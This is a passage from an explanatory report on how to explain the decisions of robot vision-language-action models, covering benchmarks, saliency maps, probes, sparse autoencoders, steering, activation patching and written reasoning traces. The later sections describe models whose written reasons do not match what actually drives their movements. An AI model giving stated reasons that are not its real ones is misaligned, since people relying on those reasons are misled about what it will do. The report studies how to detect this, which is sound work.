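Attempts can also fail for reasons other than memorisation. An arm may locate a moved tin correctly but fumble the grasp because it has never practised at that spot, and a success rate does not distinguish this failure from one caused by memorisation. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, warns that such failures alone do not establish memorisation. Watching where the arm goes is more informative than the success rate, as are experiments in which Grant and colleagues inject activations from one run into another.

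### How newer models do

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on eight tasks, two from each LIBERO suite. The most useful test for explanation swaps two objects, so that something else is in the target's usual place. This table averages the results over the three suites where the swap applied. Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA are world action models, like GR00T 2, and the others are VLAs.

| Model | Success, normal layout | Target moved or turned | Two objects swapped |
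|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| π0.5 | 93% | 73% | 65% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98% | 64% | 7% |
| LingBot-VA | 99% | 60% | 6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90% | 38% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 36% | 6% |

The normal scores differ by less than ten points, but the swap scores differ by more than seventy. A fixed path would take the arm to the wrong object after a swap, so the successes of π0.5 and MolmoAct2 are good evidence that the object's actual position often guides them.

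Scores depend on the test as well as the model. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) reports that π0.5 averaged 26.8% on LIBERO-PRO when objects moved and 24.8% when the task changed. The paper's own model, which computes an internal plan before it acts, averaged 39.3% and 37.1%. *RageVLA* (2026), a model trained on deliberately varied data, scored between 94% and 96.5% on a suite with swapped objects, so such low scores aren't inevitable.

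Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen too. π0 scored 53.6% when Fei and colleagues introduced the benchmark. π0.5 averages 85.7%, according to *Is Success All You Need?* (2026), and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a new world action model. But the average includes tests that change the lighting, background or camera noise, which reveal little about whether the arm follows the instruction, and *ΔWAM* notes that large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. The benchmark was also flawed because most of its instructions had the settings of the disturbance appended to them. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) removes this stray text before testing.

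When a robot fetches a tin of soup, the explanation "because you asked for it" may be true of one model but not another. To find out whether it is true of a particular model, someone has to move the tin or ask for a different one and see how the robot responds.

### A cause many steps back

When a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) fails, the cause may lie in an earlier decision. If a robot drops a plate because its gripper closed a centimetre too far to one side ten seconds earlier, the last camera image shows only a tilted plate.

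Action chunks add a delay between what a robot sees and what it does. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 ran at 20 steps a second and produced chunks of 16 steps. The robot carried out eight of them before the model computed the next chunk, so a movement could be based on an image up to 0.4 seconds old. Computing new chunks more often doesn't reliably improve success. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* disturbed five policies during a task and found an average success rate of 21.6% when they completed each chunk before using a new image, 24.1% when they carried out half, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth.

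The same paper reports tests in which the camera pictures were frozen for part of an otherwise normal task. π0.5 still succeeded in 71% to 93% of attempts, depending on when the freeze began, so it often didn't need new pictures during that time. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 33% to 55%. Explaining a decision by something in the current picture is therefore riskier for some models than for others.

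In a simulator, an engineer can search for the decisive moment by returning to each earlier decision, trying other movements and checking whether the plate still breaks. At 0.4 seconds per decision, a 15-second attempt contains about 38 decisions, so trying ten alternatives for each takes 380 reruns. On a real robot, someone would have to reset the kitchen before each rerun. The engineer also needs the noise from the original run. Without it, a log of pictures and motor commands can show what the robot did but may not be enough to reproduce the decision.

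### Training data out of sight

An engineer may find that a robot's arm always goes to the same place on the table, whatever is there. The cause lies in the demonstrations used to train the model. With LIBERO, researchers can check the training set to see where objects such as a basket stood. Companies rarely publish all the data behind their commercial vision-language-action models, so a hospital that buys such a robot can describe the behavior but can't trace it to its source.

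It is hard to trace a robot's behavior to the demonstrations it learned from. Publishing the model's weights wouldn't solve this, because they don't record which demonstration shaped which parameter. Even a developer with all the data has trouble, since training adjusts the same parameters repeatedly on different examples. The developer can test a suspicion by removing some demonstrations and training again, but that takes far more computation than rerunning one decision. Knowing where a robot learned a behavior matters most to the people who must decide whether a fault will recur elsewhere.

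### Hiding parts of the input

In a widely used method called input attribution, or saliency, researchers hide part of the input, run the model again and measure how much the robot's movement changes. They need neither named activations nor the training data. Because they test the effect of changing the input, their explanation is more likely to be faithful to the model than a guess based on the scene.

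In this example with invented figures, the arm from earlier is carrying a tin of soup towards the basket, and its next movement is 3.0 cm to the right and 1.0 cm forward. An engineer hides one item at a time, keeps the starting noise fixed, and adds up the squared changes in the two numbers.

| Hidden item | New movement (cm) | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Tin in the gripper | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.0² + 0.5² = 4.25 |
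| Edge of the table | (2.0, 2.0) | 1.0² + 1.0² = 2.00 |
| The word "basket" | (3.0, 0.8) | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Basket | (2.9, 1.0) | 0.1² = 0.01 |

The basket comes last, so the onlooker's explanation that the arm is heading for it would be poorly supported. The engineer would investigate the table edge.

Hiding one item at a time goes wrong when two inputs carry the same information. If two cameras show the table edge, the model can use either view, and hiding one changes nothing. Both views then score zero, although the movement depends on the edge. Zhang and colleagues therefore hide many patches at once, at random. They blur the patches instead of blacking them out, since a picture full of black squares would be unlike anything in training. The score of patch i is

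S_i = (1 / (N·q)) · Σ_k h_ik · ‖a_k − a‖²

where N is the number of random masks, q the probability that a mask hides any given patch, and h_ik is 1 if mask k hides patch i and 0 otherwise. The original movement is a, and a_k is the movement under mask k. On average, the score equals the mean squared change across the masks that hide the patch.

Suppose q is one half, and the movement changes by a squared distance of 4 only when both views of the edge are hidden. The left view scores 2 because half of the masks that hide it also hide the right view. A poster on the wall has no effect on the movement, but it scores 1 because a quarter of the masks that hide it also hide both views of the edge. The ranking is right, but the poster's score is not zero, so only the order of the scores is meaningful.

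### What the scores predicted

Zhang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 others. It succeeded in 59% of attempts on the trained tasks, 29% on new tasks that resembled them and 17% on new tasks that had nothing in common with them. For each task, the researchers calculated what share of the top 10% of the score map lay on irrelevant background.

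The policy succeeded less often when that share was larger, with a correlation of −0.77 across 41 tasks and five random seeds. This makes the measure a promising warning sign, but the plot combines trained and untrained tasks, so part of the correlation may just reflect the difference between them. The researchers also tried five cut-offs and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation.

They then altered the background in 1,000 recorded attempts and tested whether larger changes in the movement came with larger changes in the map. The correlation was 0.64 to 0.78 for their masking method, depending on the type of alteration, and 0.49 to 0.64 for maps of the network's attention. The comparison somewhat favours masking, because masking scores are calculated from changes in the movement. The attention maps also came from the vision encoder, before the instruction enters the model, so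 they could not have shown any effect of the words.

Producing one map with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary decision, so the method suits an engineer reviewing a log better than a bystander in a corridor.

### How heat maps and attention maps mislead

Researchers usually show the scores as a heat map, with bright colours over the patches that matter most. A bright spot on the tin shows where the model was sensitive, but not what it was responding to. The cause could be the tin's colour, its position or its role as an obstacle, but most viewers will assume the model recognised the soup. The map also covers only one moment, so it can't reveal a bad grasp ten seconds earlier.

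The choice of camera view also matters. In a jar-closing example from Zhang and colleagues, where the background shapes had been altered, 6% of the top patches in the wrist camera's view lay on irrelevant background, compared with 56% in the front camera's view. Someone who saw only the wrist view would conclude that the policy attends to the right things.

Squared distance also assumes that the model has one preferred movement and that hiding a patch shifts that movement slightly. A robot in front of a box may have two good movements, one on each side. Hiding an unimportant patch can then switch the robot's movement from left to right, which gives that patch a very high score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their mathematical justification treats the policy's output as a single bell curve, but the output of a flow matching policy doesn't have that shape when there are two good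 movements.

Attention maps take almost no extra computation, because the network computes attention weights anyway. In each layer of a transformer, these weights set how much each token takes from every other token. A token's effect depends on both its weight and what it passes on, although people often read a high weight alone as "the robot was looking at this". For example, a patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5, more than five times as much, even though it looks dark on the map. After a few layers, the token that started as the tin's patch also contains information from the rest of the picture, so a high weight on it needn't mean that the tin mattered.

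A stable explanation map isn't necessarily a faithful one. Zhang and colleagues added slight noise to the background and compared the maps before and after. The most stable maps, with a similarity of 0.999 out of 1, showed only the size of each patch's internal vector. These maps were also the least closely linked to changes in the robot's movement, at 0.33 to 0.47.

### Is a human standard enough?

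People can't fully report the causes of their own decisions either. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's analysis of decisions such as loans and hiring, questions whether a loan officer who refuses an application knows every factor that influenced her. Lawyers who interviewed the same candidate may each give a different reason for the job offer. US credit law requires lenders to state the main reasons for a refusal, but not how they weighed each factor. The article concludes that, in most cases, generative AI can already meet the standard of explanation people expect of human decision-makers.

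The argument works against the demand for a complete account of a robot's decision. The nurse doesn't need to know what three billion parameters did, just as she doesn't need to know what a porter's neurons did. The argument works less well against the demand that the stated reasons be the real ones. Debevoise's example is a tool that scores CVs and can name the two factors that weighed most. A VLA provides no such list. The article also says that a language model's account of its own output is almost certainly inaccurate, and the same problem applies to VLAs that write out their reasons.

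A person's stated reason, even an incomplete one, usually helps others predict what that person will do. If a porter says he is putting the soup in the basket and someone moves the basket five centimetres, he will still put the soup in it. The VLA that dropped the soup on the floor did not adjust to the basket's new position, although "putting the soup in the basket" had described its behaviour perfectly until then. People can rely on partial explanations from one another because they share a lot of knowledge about how people act, and little of that knowledge applies to a VLA.

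A colleague can review a loan officer's refusal before it does harm, but a robot arm moves before anyone can object. Every robot that runs the same weights may also share the same fault, so finding its cause is more useful than finding out why one loan officer misjudged one application.

Engineers can also restore the exact situation in which software made a decision, change one thing and run the decision again, which nobody can do with a loan officer. It would be odd to hold machines to a standard based on the limits of human self-knowledge when they don't have those limits. For the nurse, one or two reasons in plain words will often be enough, as long as someone has checked that the robot acts differently when those reasons no longer hold.

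## Reading and changing the model's internal activations

Besides moving the basket, an engineer who has the model's weights can check a stated reason by reading the activations while the robot decides, or by changing some of them to see whether the arm then moves differently. Researchers developed these methods on language models, in a field known as mechanistic interpretability, and have applied them to VLAs since about 2025. With some of these methods, the patient who got the white cup could learn whether the blue cup's position had any effect on the arm, which a probe alone can't show.

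### Linear probes

To build a probe for the height of the gripper, an engineer runs the model on a few thousand recorded camera images and saves the activations x at one layer each time. The engineer then fits weights w and an offset b so that

w · x + b

comes as close as possible to the true height. The model itself doesn't change. The usual score is R² on recordings that played no part in the fitting. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Engineers keep probes this simple on purpose, because a more powerful one might work out the height for itself from activations that contain little more than the picture.

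*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) fitted such probes to four VLAs: OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs its movements as tokens. Probes for the gripper's position reached an R² between 0.81 and 1.00. Three of these models receive the arm's position as an input, so their probes may only be recovering that input. OpenVLA received a single picture and its probes still scored in this range, so its activations must contain a position computed from the image. Probes for the movement the model was about to make did worse, especially on recordings from real robots.

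Even a high probe score doesn't show that the robot acts on the information. Grant and colleagues trained probes to tell which kind of instruction a VLA had received, such as a normal one, an empty one or one that began with "don't". The probes were right more than 99% of the time, but π0.5 often didn't act on the difference. When told not to do a task, it did so in 29 of 30 attempts. In another 460 attempts, changing the name of the object in the instruction didn't significantly change where the gripper ended up, although one of the three sets of tests was too small to be conclusive.

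### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds recurring patterns without labels, and people name the patterns afterwards. It is a second network that rewrites the activations h of one token as a list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Wᵀz + b

Each row of W is the pattern for one feature, b is an offset, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring the rebuilt activations ĥ close to h. Grant and colleagues turned the 1,024 activations per token in π0.5's action expert into 8,192 possible features, with at most 64 active at a time.

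The made-up network from earlier had only two activations, with the pattern (1, 0) for a plate, (0.6, 0.8) for a cup and (−0.6, 0.8) for an open drawer. Suppose an SAE has found exactly these patterns, with b = 0 and k = 1. For a cup, the three features come out at 0.6, 1 and 0.28, so the SAE correctly keeps only "cup". A plate next to an open drawer gives the activations (0.4, 0.8), and the features come out at 0.4, 0.88 and 0.4. The SAE again keeps only "cup", although there is no cup, and rebuilds the activations as (0.53, 0.70). The squared error is only 3% of the squared length of the original activations. Real SAEs work with many more activations, which makes patterns easier to keep apart, but a good reconstruction still doesn't guarantee that the features are named correctly.

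Researchers name a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found features in π0.5 for events such as grasping and carrying an object. These general features tend to switch on briefly in many different episodes. The large majority of features, however, belonged to sequences from particular training demonstrations, and these often stay on for a long stretch of an episode. The researchers labelled a sample of features by hand and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest, using measures such as the share of episodes in which a feature appears. General features were more common after training on DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot recordings, than after training on small datasets.

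An engineer might find the memorised features more useful than the general ones, because they show which demonstrations a movement came from, which is hard to discover from the weights alone. They don't help a nurse, because "this resembles demonstration 212" doesn't tell a nurse why the robot moved as it did.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses similar measures to compare VLAs with world action models, because probes alone don't provide a set of features that researchers can reuse across models. Even a well-named feature may have no effect on the robot. When Grant and colleagues deleted single features associated with a concept, success didn't change in 54% of cases for π0.5 and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They think several features represent the same concept, so the model doesn't depend on any one of them.

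### When a good reconstruction disables the robot

The action expert of π0.5 has 50 action tokens, one for each step of the action chunk. Grant and colleagues trained an SAE on the average of these tokens' activations, which gives one list of features instead of 50. When they wrote the SAE's reconstruction of the average back into all 50 positions while the robot worked, success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though R² stayed above 0.95. With an SAE that treated each token separately, success was 81.3%.

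Averaging removes the differences between steps. If an activation is +1 during the 25 steps when the gripper should stay open and −1 during the 25 when it should close, its average is 0. The SAE can reconstruct that 0 perfectly, but the robot no longer has a signal for when to close its gripper.

However, SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, succeeded about equally often with either kind of SAE. The way researchers write the SAE's output back into the model also matters. In small tests that kept the original activations and added only the SAE's edits, OpenVLA-OFT's success with averaged features rose from 0% to 73.3%, but π0.5 has not been tested this way. The original OpenVLA picks each movement value from 256 fixed steps, so a small error can make it pick the wrong one. SAEs with an R² of 0.87 to 0.96 cut its success to zero at every layer except the last. R² is therefore a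 poor test of an SAE for a robot, and researchers need rollouts to check whether the features preserve what the policy uses.

### Changing speed, grip and choice of object

Steering means changing activations in a chosen direction while the robot works. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the direction has at least some causal connection to it. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered speed and height without training an extra network. They used the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

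FFN(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) · w_i

The weight f_i(x) depends on the current input, but the vector w_i does not. The researchers compared each w_i with the model's vocabulary to see which words it made most likely. They then grouped vectors linked to words such as "slow" and fixed their weights at a chosen value.

In simulation, "fast" groups made OpenVLA's gripper move 27.73% further on average than "slow" groups. For tests on a physical UR5 arm, the researchers trained π0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning either in the instruction. Raising the "low" group produced the lowest paths and raising the "slow" group produced the slowest movements, but raising the "high" or "fast" group gave much the same result as no steering. Random vectors had little effect, and adding the corresponding word to the instruction had less effect than steering. In the speed test, the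 arm always carried out the unsteered movement, while the computer recorded what each steered version would have done.

These results connect the "slow" group to speed, but they don't show that the group caused a slow movement in an ordinary run. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". An explanation based on the group's name could then describe a fault as caution.

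Buurmeijer and colleagues steer with probes instead. If a probe predicts a value outside the desired range, they add the smallest change u that brings the prediction back to the limit:

u = (limit − prediction) · w / ‖w‖²

Suppose a probe with w = (0.3, 0.4) predicts that the arm will lift a cup 0.16 m, and the lower limit is 0.20 m. Since ‖w‖² is 0.25, the change to the activations is 0.04 · (0.3, 0.4) / 0.25 = (0.048, 0.064), which raises the prediction to exactly 0.20 m. The actual lift may still differ from the prediction, so the researchers tested π0.5's behaviour in rollouts. They ran the wine bottle test in simulation and the others on a physical arm.

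| Desired behaviour | No steering | Changed instruction | Method of Häon and colleagues | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

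In the last two tests, the robot only had to pick up the object, and each figure of 100% comes from 50 rollouts. The researchers stress that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

The researchers fitted the probe to earlier rollouts, labelled by the choice the arm had made, so its direction may represent the banana or anything else that differed between those runs, such as where the arm was heading. The experiment therefore doesn't show that π0.5 chose the banana because it was safe. Grant and colleagues report that SAE features from Swann and colleagues' work also steered which object π0.5 chose on a physical arm, even when the instruction was empty. These experiments show that someone can control the choice by changing the model's activations, but they don't show what normally determines it.

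### Writing one task into another

If an object always stood in the same place during training, a feature that responds to the object also responds to the place. Steering that feature can't show whether the object or the place matters. Grant and colleagues therefore replaced all the activations of a layer at once, a form of activation patching.

They recorded the activations of a robot successfully doing task A. They then put the robot in a different scene, told it to do task B, and overwrote its activations at every step with those from task A:

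h_B ← h_A

In the main experiment on π0.5, they did this in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 action tokens. The arm should go to the cup in the new scene if the activations stood for a goal such as "pick up the cup", but follow the old path if they stood for a path through space.

The full study included more than 420,000 rollouts and covered five VLAs and ACT, a small model without language input. To score an override, the researchers checked whether the movement was closer to the direction recorded for task A or for task B. They left out near-ties, where the movement's similarity to the two directions differed by no more than 0.05. The table also gives the rates with near-ties included.

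| Model | Rollouts | Override, near-ties excluded | Override, near-ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (from gripper velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The near-ties do not affect the result for π0.5, but they strongly affect the result for X-VLA. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines rates of 78.6% for the action expert and 25.6% for the vision-language part. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts alternate. The intervention was also weaker in SmolVLA, because it changed only one component's output in each layer and let the rest of the signal through. The gap between SmolVLA and π0.5 is therefore not good evidence that SmolVLA makes more use of the scene.

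The injection changed none of ACT's movements, giving an override rate of 0%. This shows that the injection had no effect at that point in the network, so ACT is a poor control for the VLAs.

### Why the override is nearly automatic

The 99.6% for π0.5 is less surprising than it looks. Once the researchers replace the last layer's output at every action token, neither the picture nor the instruction can affect the movement. Only a fixed conversion from activations to velocity remains. If the original run went from noise x₀ to movement a, its velocities added a − x₀ in total. The injected run starts from new noise x₀′ and adds the same amount, so it ends at

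x₀′ + (a − x₀) = a + (x₀′ − x₀)

With the same starting noise, the result is exactly a, as Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation. Their main simulated runs used new noise, so the movements weren't exact copies, but the recorded direction still dominated.

The same override would occur in a model with perfect vision. If someone replaced the delivery robot's wheel speeds with yesterday's, it would follow yesterday's route, but that wouldn't show that its planner doesn't use the map. When the researchers trained π0.5 on 10%, 30% and 100% of the demonstrations for a suite, the injection overrode the movement in all 54 attempts each time, which also fits this reading.

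In the controls, random activations of the same size sent the arm in task A's direction in 45.5% of 200 attempts, close to the 50% expected by chance. This rules out the objection that any large disturbance might push the policy into some familiar movement. The contents of the recorded activations therefore matter, but they could still be little more than a recording of the movement.

Partial injections are more informative because the current scene can still affect the arm. When the mix was one quarter recorded and three quarters live activations, the arm's movement followed task A in 4 of 35 attempts, and the robot still completed task B in 19. When the mix was half and half, the movement followed task A in 34 of 35 attempts. The recorded activations had more influence than the live ones in the equal mix, though the live ones may have become less effective once the arm had left its usual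 path and the cameras showed unfamiliar views.

### Tests on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial arm, after training π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, including putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When they injected the block-stacking activations while asking for the toy task, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 attempts. When they injected the toy-task activations while asking for block stacking, it did the toy task in 18 of 26 attempts and reached for the toy but failed to grasp it in the other eight. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task in 49 attempts, and with random activations it did so once in 48.

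They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 attempts, the injected arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper on empty air or whatever block was now there, and later released at the recorded position. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

These runs reused the starting noise from the recording, so the arm received the old movements, as the formula predicts. The comparison without injection is more revealing because the same policy, when asked to do the task normally, reached the moved object. Its own processing therefore took the new position into account, and the fixed position came from the recorded activations.

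The injection experiments show that the last layers of the action expert encode a specific movement through space, not a goal that the network still has to match to the scene. They don't show that π0.5 normally ignores the object's position when choosing this movement. The evidence for that comes from tests without injection, such as moving the basket. Grant and colleagues therefore go too far when they use the injection results to explain why VLAs fail when objects move.

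An engineer can learn more from a change nearer the input, because the rest of the network still has to turn it into a movement. In another experiment, researchers replaced π0.5's instruction with filler words, which cut success to 12 of 150 attempts. Adding a single direction to the instruction tokens at an early layer of the vision-language part raised this to 113, compared with 139 for the real instruction. Adding a random direction resulted in 6 successes, and adding the direction for another task resulted in 2. Similar changes worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. This is good evidence that those early activations help to select the task, but the objects were in familiar places, so the test can't distinguish selecting an object from selecting its location.

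### What happens without an instruction

Grant and colleagues also ran the models with an empty instruction. In LIBERO's goal suite, all tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In the object suite, the scene alone can identify the task.

| Model | Object suite, with → without instruction | Goal suite, with → without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
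| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 93% → 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% → 0% | not reported |

An earlier version of the work by Grant and colleagues, which studied three models, concluded that vision "completely dominates" language. The later version concludes more cautiously that language matters when the scene doesn't determine the goal. This explains why performance drops more on the goal suite, but not why SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts on the object suite or why π0.5's performance dropped so much.

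An empty instruction removes information, but it is also an unusual input that may disrupt the model. For π0.5, the researchers suggest that the policy needs some object's name to start the task, even though the name doesn't determine where the arm goes. If so, the explanation "because you asked for the soup" would be only partly true, because the request started the arm moving but something else determined where it went.

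### Which words affect the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi looked for where words influence the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and changed the instructions in five ways, using synonyms, more general words (such as "fruit" for "apple"), opposite directions, objects that weren't in the scene, or no text.

For each change, they ran the model with the original and the altered instruction and saved both sets of activations. They then ran the altered instruction again with one layer's original activations put back, and measured how far this changed the model's error, that is, its distance from the demonstrated movement. A large change means that the layer carried something from the words that mattered. Since this takes a new run for each layer, they first used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect from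 the slope of the error:

effect ≈ (a_original − a_altered) · slope of the error at a_altered

For GR00T N1.7, the estimates closely matched the full method, with a correlation of 0.95. Direction words had the largest effects, mostly in the early layers. Naming an object that wasn't there had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This agrees with the coffee-making tests, in which the previous version of the model followed position words but not colours. Asking this model for the left cup may therefore influence the arm more than asking for the blue cup.

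For π0.5, the shortcut gave a similar ranking, but its correlation with the full method was only 0.09. In several layers, it estimated almost no effect for direction words where full patching showed a strong one. Engineers can't rely on the shortcut for π0.5, even though it worked well on a model with a similar design.

The robot didn't carry out any of these movements, and the researchers always compared them with the original demonstration. The study therefore shows that changing "left" to "right" alters the computed movement, but not that the arm would go right. It also doesn't contradict the finding that π0.5 completes a task it has been told not to do, because a word can alter the velocities at one moment without changing which task the robot completes.

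### What engineers gain and what bystanders lack

An engineer can use these methods to test a suspected cause without rebuilding the kitchen for every trial. Probes are fast enough to run while the robot works, and steering with them added about 1% to the computing time in tests by Buurmeijer and colleagues. A probe for the grip could warn that the arm is about to take a mug by the rim, but engineers would have to check its accuracy early in the movement, when the activations may not yet show the eventual grip.

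Grant and colleagues also suggest where to look first after a failure. If the arm moves without hesitation to the wrong place, they suspect the action expert. If it never settles on a movement, they suspect the vision-language part. They derived these rules from faults they had caused by injecting activations, and nobody has shown that the rules hold for faults that arise in normal use. For example, if a robot goes to the wrong place because the vision-language part selected the wrong task, an engineer following the first rule would start with the wrong component.

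Probes need labelled examples as well as the model's weights. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a vector can shift between models and tasks, so an engineer can't assume that the names given to vectors still apply after the model is updated. A hospital that rents its robot's model over the internet can't do this work unless the supplier provides the activations.

A probe could at best give a person beside the robot a short announcement, such as "reaching for the white cup". This would tell them what the robot will do next, but not why it didn't choose the blue cup. To find out why, an engineer would have to find the activations that represent the blue cup, change them, and see whether the arm reached for a different cup. Someone would still have to translate the result into terms the patient understands, and any mistake in naming a feature would be repeated in the explanation.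 None of these studies gave such explanations to nurses or patients, so there is no evidence yet that they would help anyone predict what the robot will do.

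## Reasons the model writes before it acts

Some VLAs write a few sentences before they move, and developers often present this text as an explanation. The text is available without training a probe or naming features, and a patient who wants to know why a robot arm took the white cup would rather read a sentence than a list of features. But the text explains the movement only if different text would have led the robot to move differently.

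### Where the text comes from

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of embodied chain of thought, a written reasoning trace that may contain a plan, the current subtask, the next movement in words, and the positions of the gripper and the objects. DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters, writes a new trace for every ten steps of movement. When it is told to turn on a stove, its trace gives the locations of the stove and its knob, mentions that the arm is close by, and ends with "Turn the knob on the stove."

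The model learns to write such text from examples that other AI models usually write. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini a video of each demonstration and its task. Gemini divided the video into segments and wrote a one-sentence plan for each, and people checked the results. Like the subtask labels for π0.5, these sentences are based on watching the behaviour from outside, so a policy that imitates them learns to write plausible explanations whether or not its movements match them.

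### Two paths from the picture to the movement

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the decision of such a policy as

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) · π(z | o)

Here o is everything the policy receives, z the trace and a the action. The policy samples a trace from the observation, then an action from the trace and the observation together. Because o appears in the action's factor too, the picture can affect the movement directly as well as through the text. Just as a policy can learn to ignore its instruction, it can learn to ignore its trace:

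π(a | z, o) = π(a | o)

Imitation doesn't prevent this either, because the text and the movement both fit the picture in the training data.

Suppose two cars both write "pedestrian ahead" when they see one and "road clear" otherwise. The first car brakes because of the text and the second because of the picture. They differ only when someone replaces the text:

| Camera picture | Text | Car that follows the text | Car that follows the picture |
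|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | "pedestrian ahead" | Brakes | Brakes |
| Empty road | "road clear" | Drives on | Drives on |
| Empty road | "pedestrian ahead" (inserted) | Brakes | Drives on |
| Pedestrian | "road clear" (inserted) | Drives on | Brakes |

A passenger who reads the text on ordinary trips can't tell which car this is. The last row also shows that a car with faithful text isn't necessarily safer.

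Developers could remove o from the action's factor, but the text would then have to contain everything the movement depends on. "Turn right", for example, doesn't specify the curve of the road. CW-Net, a driving planner that decides through named concepts, restricts what the explanation can contain instead of using free text.

### Helpful, faithful and consistent

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy produced its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to write about pedestrians may make a model better at detecting them, even if what it writes never affects its braking.

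They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. *Mechanistic* faithfulness concerns interventions. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the policy must have no way of restoring the original path from the picture. *Behavioural* faithfulness is much easier to check because it needs only the text and actions that the policy produced by itself. Taken literally, the mechanistic definition is too strict for a real car, which needs the picture to follow the bend. A more practical requirement is that changing the meaning of the text changes the movement in the corresponding direction.

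For the behavioural check, Foutter and colleagues divide the trace into a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre (z₃). If a fallen tree blocks the road, these might be "a tree blocks our lane and the next lane is clear", "we need to go round it" and "change lanes". A relation R is 1 if two items fit together and 0 if they don't, and a trace is consistent if the following product is 1:

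F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

If each stage really produced the next, a perfect judge would find that all five pairs fit, so consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness. It isn't sufficient, because the car that acts on the picture rather than on its written reason also passes. It sees a pedestrian, writes "pedestrian ahead", gives this as its reason to stop, and brakes.

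To see whether better driving goes with better reasons, the researchers compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving VLA from NVIDIA. The first was trained only to imitate examples, while the second was also trained with reinforcement learning. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the reasons the two versions wrote differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

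Reinforcement learning improved sideways accuracy most reliably when it also improved the text. But the path often improved when the text stayed much the same or got worse, including cases where neither text fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues reasonably call the link inconclusive. Driving can improve without the reasons improving, but the comparison can't show whether the text affected the path, because nobody changed the text directly.

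### Putting different words into ORION

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber did change the text. They tested three driving models in the CARLA simulator. ORION answers three questions before it drives: what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what the car should do. Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo v1.5 each write a single sentence, then use it and the images to produce a path by flow matching.

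The researchers first compared text and driving without intervening. Three language models labelled each text by whether it called for speeding up, keeping speed or slowing down, and a set of rules did the same for the speed the driving model commanded. ORION's text matched its driving most often, in 74% to 100% of cases depending on the situation and the distance. For Alpamayo v1.5, agreement fell to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car. Much of this disagreement was a matter of timing, because the Alpamayo models tended to brake early and their text still called for braking when the car was already crawling.

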